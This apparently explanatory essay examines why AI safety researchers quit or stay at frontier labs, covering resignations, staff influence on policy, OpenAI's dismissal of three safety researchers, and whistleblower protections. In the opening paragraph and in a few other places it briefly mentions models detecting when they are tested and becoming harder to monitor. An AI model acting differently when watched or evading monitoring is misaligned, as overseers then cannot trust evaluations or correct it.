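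He gave Axios a similar explanation. Models were getting harder to monitor, they often detected when someone was testing them, and the pressure to win was growing. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he left because he expected that a company under such pressure would eventually cut corners.

Coxon did not ask his colleagues to quit. In his resignation thread, which Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he asked researchers whether to keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". They could do the latter without quitting. Bengio quotes Coxon in support of leaving, but Coxon's request was closer to the July statement.

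Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about a week and a half earlier to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates companies' AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) doubts there will be political will to restrain AI while outsiders cannot see what the companies are building. A company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He hopes to show that independent checks are possible. Coxon's resignation led him to explain his departure sooner and at more length, but cannot have caused it.

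New York Magazine's article of 5 October drew on interviews with eight former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Coxon. Some left because they feared losing control of AI, some because they objected to military work, and some because they thought they could study unemployment better outside a company. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* ("Why have top AI researchers begun deserting their own companies?"), a Chinese account of the interviews by 不懂经 (2026), concludes that these people had known about the risks all along but had lost trust in the companies and their leaders.

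That reading fits some of the eight well. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024, found that its leaders listened carefully, said they agreed, and then did nothing. Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, which he also later left. He thought OpenAI played down the worst risks, while Anthropic needed to believe that its competitors were wicked, and both ended up building more powerful models. The reading fits Miles Brundage less well, because his objection could apply even to a company whose leaders are perfectly honest. He had led policy research at OpenAI, and later founded AVERI, an auditing organisation, because he did not think companies should audit themselves.

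Day-to-day work wore some people down. David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team in the autumn after three and a half years, having been responsible for the safety reports on 12 frontier releases. According to 不懂经, he and his colleagues went from one release to the next with hardly any time to consider deeper changes. Robinson thinks AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

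### Did outreach have anything to do with it?

None of these accounts gives a protest, a reading or an appeal from an AI-risk organisation as the reason for leaving, and Bengio's letter came too late to affect any of these departures. But people do not always know what influenced them, and outreach may have interested those who left in the subject years earlier or steered them towards a safety job. It also gave Benton somewhere to go. Coxon's and Kokotajlo's accounts suggest that events at work and loss of confidence mattered more when they decided to leave than any new argument about extinction.

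The colleagues who stayed are better evidence on this point than the leavers' explanations. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and used to manage Benton, stayed when Coxon resigned, but publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and also stayed, wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

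Hubinger and Benton worked on the same team and seem to have held much the same view of the danger, so that view cannot explain why only one of them left. They presumably differed about where they could be most useful. Another talk about the risk is therefore unlikely to persuade frontier safety staff to quit. A recruiter would do better to offer a specific job and good evidence that it matters more than their current one.

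Staying also has attractions that have little to do with safety. Coxon told the magazine that being at a lab was a way of coping with powerlessness, since a person there can at least watch the next model being trained. Kokotajlo remembered a researcher asking who would protect him now that he was nobody. People who leave give up more than their salary, and an outside organisation cannot easily replace the rest.

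### The case for joining or staying

80,000 Hours, in advice it revised substantially in 2024, says that whether to work at a frontier company is "complicated". It thinks some safety, security and governance jobs there are among the most useful anyone could have, mainly because of the access described at the start of this account. It recommends avoiding work that mainly speeds up progress towards more powerful AI, and thinks this rules out most jobs at these companies, including many in sales and operations. It also wants people to be willing to leave if they conclude that their work is harmful.

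A responsible company might also lead its competitors to act more responsibly. 80,000 Hours gave the example of Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", a set of promises about which precautions the company would take as its models became more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within about a year. The example is now somewhat weaker. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment in that policy that had applied regardless of what its rivals did, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

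Defenders of staying also make more modest arguments. Researchers who build more powerful models may take safety more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who is worried about it. Worried staff can leave a written record of their objections, which could matter after an accident, and they will still be there if the company's politics change.

Newer evidence suggests that staff can change what a company does. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent audits. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had publicly criticised.

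OpenAI disputes part of this story. A spokesperson told Curi that what the company was seeing in its own technology ultimately drove its positions. Executives had also noticed a public backlash and may have preferred to shape rules that were coming anyway. But Brockman's reversal is hard to explain by the technology alone, and the researchers had been complaining about that group, so they probably deserve some of the credit.

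They had influence because OpenAI could not easily replace them. Pay for the most sought-after researchers had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and one OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to embrace regulation to keep such people. So leaving and staying conflict less than Bengio's letter suggests. An executive has more reason to listen to worried staff if some of their colleagues have recently quit, though if all the worried staff left at once, nobody would remain inside to threaten to quit.

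### What safety staff give a company

Critics answer that a company gains more from its safety staff than the public does. The company can point to their research when lawmakers propose stricter rules, and it can attract idealistic engineers, some of whom end up making the models more powerful. One critic of the 80,000 Hours job board complained that it presented ordinary engineering and support posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems, without warning applicants about the companies' records. 80,000 Hours took down one of the jobs he had flagged and kept most of the others.

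Some research that makes AI products safer can also help companies sell them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a way to make systems do what people want. It also made chatbots much more useful, and 80,000 Hours accepts that it has arguably sped up the whole field.

Robinson's account also supports the critics. If the people who write the safety reports spend all their time preparing for the next launch, their presence may reassure the public without giving them much chance to change anything. They might do better as outside auditors, who have no launch to prepare for. But auditors depend on what companies let them see, and someone inside has to be willing to show them.

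Taking a job at an AI company can also change a person's views. Several people whom 80,000 Hours consulted warned that new staff may come to worry less about AI risk because their colleagues worry less. At Anthropic, where colleagues are often very worried, the danger may instead be that new staff come to accept the race as inevitable. Coxon told Time that many people there had done so and concentrated on doing their own part as safely as they could.

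### Would someone worse take the job?

Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they think less conscientious people will take their places if they stop. OpenAI's experience in 2024 offers a rough test of this belief. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence there, and that gradual departures had left only about 16. If OpenAI had quickly hired a less careful person for each vacancy, the group would have stayed at about 30.

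Kokotajlo's figures suggest that many of these jobs went unfilled for some months. If the work was useful, that could be worse than hiring a careless replacement. But he was a critic who had himself resigned, and he may have counted only the original 30 and left out newcomers. He also thought people were giving up because the company had shifted its attention to products. If he was right, the decline in safety work partly caused the departures, and staying might not have saved that work.

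The calculation is different for someone like Coxon, who made models more capable. Suppose one member of a team of 100 resigns. The post stays empty for three months, the new hire works at half speed for another three, and for the following 18 months produces 10 per cent less than the person who left. Over two years the team loses 3 + 1.5 + 1.8 = 6.3 months of work out of 2,400, or about a quarter of one per cent. If progress depends only on the team's labour, the resignation delays it by about two days.

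These numbers are invented, and losing a star researcher would hurt the company more. But AI is taking over more of the research, which reduces the harm. Departures on this scale would slow a company noticeably only if many people left together and it could not replace them. Coxon had an effect mostly because people heard him. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and senior colleagues confirmed what he had written. The hundredth such resignation will get far less attention, so Bengio's request would have to work mainly through what people do after they leave.

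### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Some staff try to stay and work closely with people outside. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing information with an outside safety organisation. On 8 October, the day Bengio's letter appeared, the three published an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, and OpenAI replied the next day.

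Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) give these details of the individual cases:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, she had asked IT to remove it, and she reported opening a sensitive message "within minutes" |
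| Balesni | No specific reason made public | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

OpenAI itself had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The researchers' letter said the company was developing its internal policies "in real time" during that work, and that Korbak believed he was following them. The letter also said Balesni had been working with other companies to keep advanced models monitorable, with support from OpenAI board members and executives. The three denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

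OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, but the company did not tell reporters which policies or information were involved. An internal memo praised the researchers' work and said the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included placing outside safety auditors inside the company.

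Outsiders cannot tell who is right. All three had posted publicly in September about safety or the need to slow down, so it is reasonable to suspect retaliation. But many other OpenAI staff had signed the July statement, so the company is very unlikely to have dismissed these three merely for holding that opinion. The explanations they report also differ, so OpenAI could have had good grounds in one case and poor grounds in another. An employer may have legitimate reasons to keep personnel matters private, but OpenAI's silence leaves the remaining staff unsure what they can say publicly without risking dismissal.

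That uncertainty does harm even if OpenAI was entirely in the right. Wang said the message to staff was that they "could be next, without being told why". A researcher who used to ring METR with a question may now ask a lawyer first, or not ring at all. AI-risk organisations that want inside information should probably ask companies to agree in writing what named staff may share. This would be slower than an informal chat, but employees could point to the agreement if the company later objected.

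### Help for people who speak out or leave

Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from disparaging the company or mentioning that the agreements existed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how the group behind the "Right to Warn" letter complained about this and other "hardball tactics" that June. Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement, although he expected to lose shares he already owned. OpenAI gave up the practice after a public outcry, and he kept the shares.

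Legal help has improved since then, but it has gaps. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented the "Right to Warn" group without charge. California's 2025 law forbids frontier developers from punishing staff responsible for assessing or managing serious risks if they report a grave danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists. The law also gives less protection to engineers who don't work on risk, even if they notice the problem themselves.

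Financial help is harder to arrange. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares but still had OpenAI shares from an earlier job, so his example may not reassure someone whose savings all depend on one employer. A BlueDot transition grant would replace only a small part of what a senior researcher gives up by leaving. Benton had another job to go to, which is the simplest form of help.
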